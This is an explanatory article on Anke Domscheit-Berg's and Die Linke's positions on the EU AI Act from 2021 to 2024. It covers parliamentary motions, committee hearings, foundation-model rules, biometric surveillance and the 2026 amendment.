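# Anke Domscheit-Berg on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

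## Who Domscheit-Berg is and how a Bundestag member could influence the AI Act

Anke Domscheit-Berg is a German publicist and activist who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, for the left-wing party Die Linke from October 2017 until 2025. She was a member throughout the making of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force in 2024. She had no vote on the Act, because the European Parliament adopts EU laws together with the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, and Die Linke was in opposition throughout. As an opposition member, she could press the German government on what to ask for in Brussels and, later, on how to make the choices the Act left to national law.

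### An internet policy speaker in opposition

The OECD's directory of parliamentarians lists Domscheit-Berg as Die Linke's speaker for internet policy, a member of the Bundestag's digital committee, and a deputy member of the committees for transport and for education and research. Domscheit-Berg had worked for many years on privacy, internet freedom, open government and the future of work. In an interview published as heise online's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, the computer magazine c't looked back on Domscheit-Berg's eight years in parliament and highlighted the questions to the federal government that had made headlines. Some concerned the share of open source software in federal development contracts, and others concerned lobbying contacts between the government and the software companies SAP and Microsoft.

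In the parliamentary term that began in 2021, Domscheit-Berg was a full member of the Digital Affairs Committee, the lead Bundestag committee for her party's main AI Act motion. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) shows that the governing coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP held 19 of the committee's 34 full seats. Die Linke held two, filled by Domscheit-Berg and Petra Sitte. By the hearing on 15 May 2024, recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Die Linke had shrunk from a full parliamentary group to a *Gruppe*, a status with fewer rights, and Domscheit-Berg was its only full member on the committee, with Sitte as deputy. Domscheit-Berg still held the seat in January 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025).

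### The Act's timetable and its risk levels

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to an early legal analysis by Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann. The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, began immediately and ended in a deal in December 2023. Parliament passed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages.

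The Act has four levels of risk, and the obligations depend on the level:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices. Social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score, is one of them.
- **High risk.** Providers may put these systems on the market only if they meet set requirements. Software that sifts job applications belongs here.
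- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness. People who write to a chatbot, for example, must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** A spam filter carries next to no new obligations.

Most of the argument in Germany concerned the second level. Joachim Bühler, managing director of the association of TÜV inspection companies, told the Digital Affairs Committee in 2022 that an estimated 5 to 15 percent of AI would fall into the high-risk class. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who spoke for the German AI Association at the same hearing, thought the class was so wide that it would include any Google search. Both had a stake in how wide the class was, since Bühler's members sell technical inspections and the companies Glauner represented would have to pay for compliance.

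### Routes from the Bundestag to Brussels

A Bundestag member's most direct way to influence the AI Act is through Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution. It requires the government to let the Bundestag state a position before the government takes part in EU lawmaking, and to take that position into account when negotiating. The government does not have to follow the position, but this obligation is still more than an opposition party can usually demand. However, the Bundestag itself must adopt the position. An opposition party can draft one and force a debate on it, but needs votes from other parties to pass it.

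Die Linke tried this route with the motion *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, dated 20 June 2023, six days after the European Parliament had settled its position. In it, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) asked the Bundestag to commit the government to stricter rules on high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and biometric surveillance, among other things.

The plenary took up the motion on 6 July as the last item of the day. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 115. Sitzung* (2023) shows that 26 minutes were set aside for it and that the sitting closed at 23:12. Sitte opened for Die Linke and compared untested AI to an unapproved medicine. Armand Zorn of the SPD thanked Die Linke for another chance to discuss the Act, then asked where the party had been in recent months, since the SPD had adopted a position paper in January. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser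 of the FDP accused the motion's sponsors of hostility to technology. The plenary then referred the motion to committee.

The Digital Affairs Committee discussed the motion on 8 November, four and a half months after its submission. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023), the speakers for the SPD, CDU/CSU, FDP and AfD said their groups would not support it. Tabea Rößner of the Greens agreed with much of it but rejected a central demand about the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Anna Christmann, representing the economics ministry, expected the next trilogue round on 6 December, so even if a majority had supported the motion that afternoon, the government would have had only four weeks to act on the Bundestag's position.

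The motion still put the other parties on record and gave Sitte an occasion to ask the ministry in public whether the government would accept face recognition on stored recordings. Christmann replied that the government was still coordinating its view on that point. The ministry almost had no time to answer, because the committee gives each group three minutes for questions and answers together, and Sitte, who was used to the rules of the research committee, had spent all three on the statement and the questions. The chair, Anna Kassautzki, allowed the ministry two extra minutes at the end. Opposition parties with quite different views also used motions. The CDU/CSU had its own motion on the Act, which called for rules friendlier to innovation, on the committee's agenda for the following week.

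A parliamentary group can submit a minor interpellation, a list of questions that the government must answer in writing, without needing a majority. On 17 July 2023, eleven days after the plenary debate, Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues (2023) submitted *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*, which contained 34 numbered questions, many with several parts. They asked which German authorities might supervise the Act, and whether a school that used ChatGPT in lessons could take on the legal duties of a provider. In its June motion, the party had called for qualified staff to assess every AI system in federal use by a standard set of risk classes, and for an independent body to review the systems each year. In the interpellation it asked, in nearly the same words, whether the government supported this for all public authorities.

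The government's answers can also supply material for later motions. Sitte and colleagues based part of the June motion on replies to two earlier interpellations about AI in federal ministries and agencies, and in the plenary debate Sitte put the number of applications in federal use at 100. Asking such questions was probably the most productive instrument for a party with few votes, because it yielded facts that the government would otherwise have had no reason to publish.

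Exchanges in committee were shorter. At the September 2022 hearing on the Act, each group had five minutes per round to question the invited experts. In the November 2023 session, Domscheit-Berg used this format to ask Klaus Müller, the head of the Federal Network Agency, how the complaints office planned under the EU's Digital Services Act would work. Die Linke's two members had evidently divided the agenda that day, with Sitte taking the AI Act. Parties can also push for hearings. Die Linke claimed part of the credit for those that several committees held on generative AI in 2023, including the one on 24 May recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023).

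After the European Parliament passed the Act, pressure on the negotiators could achieve little, and national law became the target. *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024), a motion the Bundestag printed a week after that vote, called for a German ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. It was an ordinary motion, without the Article 23(3) label, and it also needed a majority.

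Interviews, press releases and posts need no formal procedure. They are also where a politician is most likely to speak alone, without co-signatories or a party line agreed in advance.

### First reactions in 2021 and 2022

The earliest position on the Act found under Domscheit-Berg's name is the motion of June 2023, more than two years after the Commission's proposal. As an internet policy speaker, Domscheit-Berg may well have commented on the draft in 2021 or 2022 in an interview or online, and such remarks are easy to miss. But the evidence found so far does not show Domscheit-Berg's first reaction to the proposal, and the later demands should not be assumed to date from 2021.

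The arguments that the committee heard in those early years are better documented. On 26 September 2022, it heard experts on the Act, while the Council was still working on its position and before ChatGPT was released. Glauner objected that the draft's definition of AI covered all statistical methods and would include even a pocket calculator. He warned that the Act in that form would make AI in Europe impossible. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, feared that start-ups could not hire whole teams to write the documentation, as a firm like Amazon Web Services could.

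Others found the draft too weak. Bühler wanted outside inspectors to test every high-risk system and could not see why, among stand-alone AI products, the Commission required this only for face recognition. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that studies automated decisions, pointed out that the draft gave no rights to the people these decisions affect. Müller also asked for stricter duties on organisations that use AI systems and for a public database showing where they use them. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, brought up the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, in which an automated system wrongly marked tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters.

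The motion of June 2023 is much closer to this second camp. Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and their colleagues also wanted high-risk systems checked before sale, although by a public authority, and a right to an explanation for people affected by automated decisions. It is unclear whether they took these ideas from the hearing, since campaigners had been making similar demands elsewhere. Domscheit-Berg's place on the membership list does not show that she attended that day or agreed with any of the experts.

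### What carries Domscheit-Berg's name

The parliamentary papers on the Act differ a good deal in how much they reveal about Domscheit-Berg personally.

| Date | Document | Domscheit-Berg's part | Lead or speaker for Die Linke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2023 | Sitte and colleagues, motion under Article 23(3) | Co-signed, second of 12 names | Sitte |
| 6 July 2023 | Bundestag, plenary debate on that motion | One interjection, wording not recorded | Sitte |
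| 17 July 2023 | Sitte and colleagues, minor interpellation | Co-signed, fifth of 13 names | Sitte |
| 8 November 2023 | Bundestag, committee debate on the June motion | Full committee member | Sitte |
| 19 March 2024 | Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, motion on biometric identification | Signed first of 10 names | Domscheit-Berg |

Most of each list of names is alphabetical. The June 2023 motion lists Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and Nicole Gohlke first, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that Domscheit-Berg was one of its main sponsors. In the interpellation, only Sitte and Gohlke are out of order. Domscheit-Berg is fifth, in alphabetical position, so the signature shows little more than support for the questions. The March 2024 motion lists Domscheit-Berg first and Sitte second. Of the three papers, it is the best evidence of a personal priority, but like the others it also represents the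 party's position. The leaders of the *Gruppe* approved it, as the leaders of the larger parliamentary group had approved both 2023 papers.

Speeches would normally show what a member thinks in his or her own words, but they are the largest gap in the record on Domscheit-Berg. In the plenary debate of July 2023, Zorn rejected classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk and said that the law should regulate how people use the technology rather than the technology itself. The stenographers noted that Domscheit-Berg called out at that point, but her words are lost. She was probably objecting, since Zorn was attacking a demand she had co-signed.

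## Risk classes and general-purpose AI

Domscheit-Berg spoke about foundation models, large models like those behind ChatGPT that developers can adapt to many tasks, on 24 May 2023, when the Digital Affairs Committee heard experts on generative AI. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), she asked Catelijne Muller of ALLAI whether national or international authorities should check high-risk systems, foundation models and their applications before release. She added that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed this to the US Senate. Muller said yes. The draft Act let providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, except for biometric systems, and Muller wanted a third party to assess them instead.

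Domscheit-Berg probably held the view behind her question, since she brought up Altman in support of the idea and four weeks later co-signed a motion that asked for much the same thing. In the hearing she then turned to the government's own AI systems. In its reply to her interpellation, the government had conceded that no binding model for classifying them by risk existed yet. It had also refused to say anything about AI in the police and intelligence services, which she said worried her because fundamental rights are especially at risk there. Her last question was whether the draft dealt adequately with the security risks of generative AI, such as faulty AI-written software in mass circulation. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of the Federal Office for Information Security, doubted that the draft went into such depth and expected more specific rules to follow.

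### The demands of June 2023

The motion by Sitte and colleagues left the Act's risk levels in place and asked for stricter rules within them. On high-risk systems and general-purpose AI, Die Linke wanted the government to negotiate for the following:

- A supervisory authority checks every high-risk system before it goes on the market. Germany gives its authority enough money to do so.
- All high-risk systems count as equally risky, with no gradations inside the class.
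- Foundation models and general-purpose systems have the same status as high-risk systems.
- Anyone who uses AI to generate content must label it clearly, unless the use is purely private and the content stays unpublished.
- The Act assigns responsibility for compliance either to the provider or to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and this assignment cannot change later.
- People whom an automated or partly automated decision significantly affects can demand that a human review it. They can also see the personal data behind it and learn how the system reached its result and what would have led to a better one.

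One of the motion's smaller points would have ended the draft's exemption for research prototypes when a system was open to users outside the research institutions involved. Sitte had pointed out at the May hearing that ChatGPT could pass for such a prototype while millions of people were using it. The motion also included time limits for all tests under real conditions, and bans on AI that grades schoolchildren or covertly influences elections.

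Sitte and colleagues argued that the makers of large models could bear such duties because the Bundestag's hearings had shown that providers of generative AI have the most extensive technical means of complying. Two experts at the May hearing made a fuller case for regulating the models themselves. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology regulation at Oxford, compared a foundation model to clay. One company supplies the clay, another makes a vase from it, and a customer puts flowers in the vase or throws it at somebody's head. The supplier has to make sure that the clay is not poisonous. Wachter argued that problems of bias, data protection and explainability likewise begin in the foundation model and carry over into whatever others build with it. Muller, in a written statement, described a trend towards ever fewer and more general models, which can fail unexpectedly. A single fault can then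 affect many applications.

Neither argument appears in Die Linke's motion, although both support its demand on foundation models. Wachter's also counts against the motion's demand that either the provider or the deployer alone be responsible, because she wanted the model's developer, the product's maker and the user all to be liable.

The point about ability to comply is sound for the largest companies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had advised the European Parliament on the Act, told the hearing that some compliance costs are fixed. He feared a duopoly because Google and Microsoft could easily bear these costs and smaller European firms could not. At a Science Media Center (2024) press briefing some months later, one expert thought that start-ups building advanced foundation models could usually afford compliance too, because development itself is so expensive, but that small and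 medium-sized firms would have more trouble, particularly in the high-risk area. The motion, however, had no lower limit and would have given a small company's general-purpose system the same status as OpenAI's. Its reasoning therefore supports a narrower demand than the one Die Linke made.

### One example under three sets of rules

Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's data protection commissioner, told the May hearing that he had asked ChatGPT for his own CV. It invented nearly everything except his current job, describing him as a lawyer who had worked as an assistant at a university chair, when he was a computer scientist from an AI research institution. Kelber called this ridiculous, then asked what would happen if the same thing occurred when someone applied for a job, a flat or insurance.

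Suppose company A trains a language model. Company B uses it to build software that ranks job applications, and employer C buys the software. D applies for a job at C, and the software ranks D near the bottom because the model garbled part of D's work history.

| | June 2023 motion | Rules for applications only | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, model developer** | Authority checks the model before release | No check of the model | Documentation duties, plus safety tests for the largest models, but no official approval |
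| **B, maker of the tool** | Authority checks the tool before sale | B or an outside body checks the tool before sale | B checks its own tool before sale, from December 2027 |
| **C, employer** | Responsible only if the law assigns responsibility to deployers | Duties when using the tool, if the law sets any | Must follow B's instructions and have a competent person oversee the tool |
| **D, applicant** | Human review, explanation and access to the data | Whatever rights the law adds | Explanation from C |

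Under the motion, an authority would examine this system twice. The first check would take place before anyone knew that the model would be used in recruitment. Officials could inspect the training data and measure how often the model invents facts, but they could not test whether B's software ranks women lower than men until the second check, because that software would not exist yet. The first check therefore helps mainly with faults that B can neither see nor repair. A tendency to invent biographies is partly such a fault. B cannot retrain A's model, but it can restrict the model to the documents D submitted and test whether it uses only those.

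Sitte and colleagues did not say whether A would need a new check for every update, though this largely determines the burden for models that change every few months.

If the law regulates only the application, nearly all the compliance work falls to B, which may not know what data A used. Hacker proposed rights to information along the whole chain because normally no single company knows enough to comply on its own.

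### The replies of the other parties

The Bundestag's record of the plenary debate of 6 July 2023 shows that Sitte also called for openness about the sources of training data and criticised large companies for developing AI behind closed doors. Zorn of the SPD liked the labelling duty and the transparency register, but Zorn's main objection, which drew Domscheit-Berg's interjection, was that the law should regulate uses rather than the technology.

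This objection does answer the motion, because if the danger depends on the use, A would have to manage the risks of uses it knows nothing about. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha had argued in May that people can write nasty letters on a computer, but that this is no reason to hold its manufacturer to account. Hacker spoke of a million possible uses that no developer could go through in advance. He still wanted minimum standards for every foundation model, for instance on training data, and would have moved only the risk management to the application. Zorn did not allow for such standards and instead proposed the regulatory sandbox, a protected setting in which companies develop AI together with the authorities before they market it. A sandbox is useful for developers who choose to take part, but it does little about those who do not.

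Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU preferred to extend existing laws sector by sector and begged the house not to let the blanket high-risk class become reality. Jarzombek did see a need for global standards against superintelligence, but considered them a different matter from the small-scale regulation in the motion.

Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU made the most precise criticism in the committee session of 8 November, arguing that a blanket class for foundation models makes no sense within the logic of the Act (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung*, 2023). The Act classifies systems by purpose, and a foundation model has no single purpose. The same model may write birthday poems and rank job applicants, and the motion would have imposed high-risk duties in both cases. I find no reply to this in the motion or in Sitte's remarks that day.

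Kemmer was less convincing on the demand to treat all high-risk systems alike. She took it to mean that an application must fall into the same category in every context. But the motion's wording covers only systems already in the high-risk class, so it would not have moved anything into that class.

Tabea Rößner of the Greens supported the public register and the training programmes. For foundation models she wanted a more balanced solution that could adapt to future developments, and pointed to proposals by the Greens in the European Parliament modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, had explained in May that the advantage of that model is that very large providers can have heavier duties while small ones still have some responsibility. This addresses the motion's lack of a lower limit, although Rößner did not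 specify which duties should apply to whom.

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP predicted that high-risk status would make it impossible to develop foundation models in Europe. In July he had said the work would go to China and the United States. He offered no figures for this claim about cost, though he had asked for some at the May hearing. Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI Association, replied that nobody knew exactly what compliance would cost, because the drafts kept changing, and that the bigger problem was investors who preferred the legal certainty of the United States. Companies may well have moved, but the prediction does not settle whether unchecked models do harm or who should prevent it. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD also argued from cost, but her warning of prohibitive hurdles for small firms and start-ups does point to a real weakness of the motion.

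Parsa Marvi of the SPD called the motion half-baked. He thought it was too early to name and fund a supervisory authority without a final text defining its duties.

The committee then recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) records that the SPD, CDU/CSU, Greens, FDP and AfD supported this recommendation and only Die Linke opposed it. The Legal Affairs Committee reached the same result that day.

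### The final Act and the 2026 amendment

The final Act differs greatly from the motion on high-risk systems. Providers assess their own systems for most stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and some products that already need outside testing under other EU laws.

The Act also allows a provider to conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) confirms that the provider must document this assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, and that national authorities can ask for the documents. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so B's ranking tool would almost certainly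 remain high-risk. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for it.

Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, despite a late push by Germany, France and Italy for lighter rules. They must keep technical documentation, give companies like B the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. No authority has to approve a model before its release.

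This is closer to Rößner's position than to Die Linke's, but it does regulate the technology, which Zorn had opposed. The industry association Bitkom complained in December 2023 that the negotiators had needlessly departed from an approach based on applications and risk. *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (Marvi and Zorn, 2023) presented the same deal as a world first.

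The motion's other demands fared unevenly:

- **Labelling.** Providers must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can read. Visible labels are compulsory for deepfakes and for some texts on matters of public interest, which is less than Die Linke wanted.
- **Responsibility.** It can move from one company to another. If employer C took a general-purpose chatbot and turned it into a tool for selecting applicants, C would take on the duties of a provider. Sitte had asked in November when responsibility passes to the user, and the economics ministry's closing reply did not address the question.
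- **Rights of those affected.** The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the December deal, lists a right to complain and to receive meaningful explanations. The Act contains no general right to human review. EU data protection law offers one for fully automated decisions, but Die Linke wanted to include partly automated ones.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for listed uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Providers of generative AI already on the market before August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output.

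The European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Marvi had called it premature to set up such an authority in 2023. The delays across the EU suggest that Die Linke had good reason to want an early start, even if nobody could yet know the authority's exact tasks.

The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider belongs to the same company as the developer of the underlying model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission carries it out before the system goes on sale. This is the nearest equivalent in EU law to the check by a public authority that Domscheit-Berg had asked about, but it covers few systems. It would not normally cover a recruitment tool, because the provider may assess the tool without an outside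 body.

Bitkom welcomed the postponement as urgently needed. A Bundestag motion against loosening the Act failed in committee in 2026, after Domscheit-Berg had left parliament. This time the Greens voted with Die Linke, against the CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD, according to the Bundestag's report.

The new dates matter for applicant D. If B lawfully puts its ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model to private employers after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

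## Biometric identification, policing and migration

Domscheit-Berg was the first signatory of the March 2024 motion on remote biometric identification. This technology recognises people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, voice, way of walking or another bodily trait with a database. She and her colleagues called the Act an urgently needed legal basis for AI, but thought its ban on live identification in public spaces had so many exceptions that it was hardly a ban any more.

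Domscheit-Berg and colleagues objected that the police could still use live cameras to look for somebody merely under suspicion, and that a judge could approve the search afterwards. The police need no approval to identify an unknown suspect from stored recordings. The Act also does not specify when "live" identification becomes "retrospective", so the police could film a demonstration, wait a short while and search the recording under the looser rules. Domscheit-Berg and colleagues expected the authorities to put up more cameras and keep more footage as a result. Some people would then avoid demonstrations for fear of being recognised, and the authorities could identify bystanders years later.

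The motion called on the government to draft a German law against remote biometric identification and automated emotion recognition in public spaces. It also called on the government to press for an EU-wide moratorium on AI that recognises biometric traits remotely there, live or from recordings.

Six days earlier, 17 organisations had asked the members of the Bundestag for much the same national ban in an open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), which did not include the moratorium. The signatories included Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club and the Catholic charity Caritas.

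### What the police may do under the final text

The motion cites article numbers from a draft. In the published Act, the rules on live identification by the police are in Article 5, and the rules on searches of recordings are in Article 26(10).

| | Live identification in public | Search of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| **If Germany passes no law of its own** | The ban applies | The Act allows it as a high-risk use, within data protection law |
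| **Purposes** | Finding certain victims and missing people, averting an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, finding suspects | Searches linked to an offence, criminal proceedings, a threatened offence or a missing person |
| **Offences, when the police seek a suspect** | Those listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years | Any |
| **Approval** | Beforehand; in urgent cases the police must apply within 24 hours | Beforehand or within 48 hours; none for the first identification of a suspect |
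| **In force** | Since February 2025 | From December 2027, after the postponement |

Domscheit-Berg and colleagues left out the list of offences. Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, human trafficking and armed robbery, but not breach of the peace, an obvious charge after a violent demonstration. Even epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group that campaigns against this kind of surveillance, describes the exceptions as narrowly drawn in *Keine Überwachung durch KI*. "Hardly a ban" is therefore too strong a description of whom the police may look for, but it is fairer about whom the cameras scan, because software that looks for one murder suspect at a station has to examine the face of everyone who walks past.

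The motion also gives a shortened version of the rule on approval. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve a live search before it starts. The police may start without approval only in urgent cases, and if approval is then refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

The motion is right about recordings. Under the Act, police need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the European Parliament with very different politics, made the same complaint. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, she objected that this loophole was not in the deal negotiators reached in December 2023.

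The motion is also nearly right about the boundary between live and later identification. The Act does define live identification, as identification "without a significant delay", and includes short delays to prevent evasion of the ban, but it sets no limit in minutes or hours. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. The police could therefore search footage of a march under the looser rules soon after the crowd has gone home.

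Suppose somebody at a march of 5,000 people throws a bottle and injures an officer. The police take the thrower's face from the recording and compare it with their photo database. This is a first identification, so the Act requires no approval. If they already have a suspect and search the whole recording for that person, they need approval within 48 hours. They may not identify all 5,000 marchers to see who was there, because the Act bans untargeted searches without any link to an offence. The motion does not mention this last limit, which partly addresses the concern about demonstrations. But marchers have no practical way of knowing which search the police carried out.

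### Live and retrospective identification

At the hearing of 15 May 2024, Domscheit-Berg asked Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch why the two kinds of identification violate fundamental rights in similar ways. She also asked whether Germany had to use all its leeway to pass stricter law to honour the coalition agreement. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) shows that Die Linke had only half the speaking time of a full parliamentary group, and that Domscheit-Berg spent the whole first round on this subject. Both questions presuppose the view in the motion, so they are good evidence that she held it personally.

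Vieth-Ditlmann saw no logical reason to separate real-time from retrospective biometric identification. Both carried the same risks of intimidation, abuse and discrimination. Retrospective identification also added dangers, because investigators could build profiles of people's behaviour from stored material and authorities had a reason to keep recordings for longer.

The European Commission defended the distinction between live and retrospective identification in its written answers to the committee, *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024). It argued that existing EU data protection rules for the police already covered most retrospective identification, whereas live identification was newer and had no specific rules. It added that live identification was especially intrusive because it took effect immediately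 and left little opportunity to check and correct a result.

The Commission's second reason is mainly about mistakes. If the software confuses two people during a live search, officers may stop the wrong one within minutes, while an investigator with a recording has time to check the match. Vieth-Ditlmann and Domscheit-Berg also worried about correct matches. Careful identification a week later does not help someone who fears reprisals for attending a demonstration. The shorter time to catch mistakes is a reason for stricter rules on live searches, but it does not justify allowing the first search of a recording without approval.

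### The case for police use

In the plenary debate of July 2023, Tobias Bacherle of the Greens responded to the June 2023 motion, which called for a ban without exceptions on both live biometric identification and biometric searches of recordings. He told Die Linke that a full ban was no longer being considered in the trilogue and that the European Parliament's text was the best option left. That text banned live identification altogether and allowed the police to search recordings only for serious crimes and with a court's approval.

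The forecast was realistic. The member states' governments argued that the police needed the technology, and their December 2022 position allowed its use in public spaces when strictly necessary, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*. The final text is closer to this position than to Parliament's. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* criticized the deal for setting conditions on most biometric mass surveillance practices instead of banning them.

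The hardest case for Domscheit-Berg's position is an abducted child. Under a ban without exceptions, the police could not use station cameras to search for the child automatically, even for one afternoon with a judge's approval. The motion of March 2024 does not discuss this case, perhaps because individual cases seemed irrelevant to its argument. It is based on the view that the surveillance is incompatible with human dignity, which German constitutional law does not allow the state to weigh against other interests. Readers who do not accept that premise will want to know how well the technology works.

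Die Linke took up that point two years later in a motion, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, which Domscheit-Berg did not sign because she had left parliament. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) argued in it that false alarms quickly add up even when error rates are low, and cited a 2017 trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. In a hypothetical case where cameras scan 100,000 people a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, officers get 100 false alarms a day, perhaps for one wanted person or none. Vogtschmidt and colleagues added that face recognition performs worse on women and on people with dark skin, who may therefore face more false alarms. This is a good argument against permanent scanning, but a weaker one against a short search for one child.

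### Whether Germany could pass stricter law

At the May 2024 hearing, Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's unit for AI policy, explained that states may go beyond the Act only where it expressly allows this, as it does for recordings. More generally, states may restrict how people use AI, but they may not set extra conditions for selling it. This largely answers the warning that Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association gave the committee about a patchwork of national rules. A German ban on use in public spaces would shrink the market for these systems, but companies could still sell the same product across the EU.

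Germany did not need a new law to ban live biometric searches by the police. The Commission pointed out that the AI Act's ban applies directly and that the exceptions are available only in states that legislate for them. Domscheit-Berg and colleagues wrote as if the exceptions already applied. A German statute would still have made the position clearer, and one was necessary to ban searches of recordings.

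Vieth-Ditlmann said German law had no legal basis for either kind of identification, so parliament only had to spell out the existing ban. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, agreed that the police powers some had relied on could no longer be used. But he saw a difficulty in the federal system, because the states are responsible for preventing danger and could create their own powers within the limits of the Act and the constitution. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation that brings test cases, recommended that the Federal Data Protection Act ban both kinds of matching. It conceded that this would only partly bind state authorities, although the code of criminal procedure extends that law to state police when they investigate crimes.

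Vogtschmidt and colleagues report that Germany's first regular system for live face recognition started operating around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. The state of Hesse runs it, so the law Domscheit-Berg wanted might not have stopped it.

The Act's ban on live identification covers only the police, although private companies would have been easier to restrict. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv told the hearing that people were largely defenceless against private cameras in public places. Video surveillance is regularly the most common subject of complaints in the data protection authorities' statistics. In the second round, Domscheit-Berg asked which situations a ban on private use should cover. Vieth-Ditlmann named supermarkets, petrol stations and sports bars, and thought EU data protection law already forbade identification there. Roth-Isigkeit thought an explicit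 ban was possible at any time. The reasoning in Domscheit-Berg's motion covers only the police, but its demand is worded broadly enough to include private operators.

At a Bundestag hearing in June 2024, police representatives as well as campaigners backed a ban on biometric surveillance in public, according to heise online's *Data protection amendment*.

### Emotion recognition and crime prediction

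In June 2023 Sitte and colleagues, with Domscheit-Berg as second signatory, demanded a ban without exceptions on emotion recognition systems, which infer a mood or intention from a face, voice or other bodily signals. The Act bans these systems at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are classed as high-risk, and operators usually have to tell people about them. A company may therefore still analyse hotline callers' voices for emotion, an example Ehrig gave the committee, and the police may use emotion recognition during questioning.

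The March 2024 motion was narrower: it would have banned emotion recognition only in public spaces, which would not have covered the hotline. Its signatories gave no reason for the change. The clause they cited as allowing stricter national law concerns biometric identification, so a German ban on emotion recognition would have had to rely on the general freedom to regulate use that Groß described.

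The June 2023 motion also called for a ban on AI that predicts crime, which the Act adopted only in part. The Act bans the use of AI to predict that a person will commit an offence based solely on a profile or personality traits. The police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also does not cover programs that forecast where burglaries will happen without assessing individuals. Such forecasts can still send more patrols to a poor district, where officers then record more offences, which feed into the next forecast. Die Linke's demand would have prevented this, but it would also have banned harmless forecasts.

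Sitte and colleagues also wanted to ban biometric categorisation in public, which sorts people into groups instead of naming them. The Act forbids it only where a system infers traits such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, and has exceptions for police work.

### Borders and asylum

The Act's ban on live identification does not apply at border control points, because they do not count as publicly accessible spaces. In migration and border control, authorities may use AI as a lie detector. They may also use it to assess whether a traveller poses a security risk or might migrate irregularly, to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and to identify people. The Act classes all of these uses as high-risk and sets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The EU's large migration and border databases had until the end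 of 2030 to comply under the Act as adopted.

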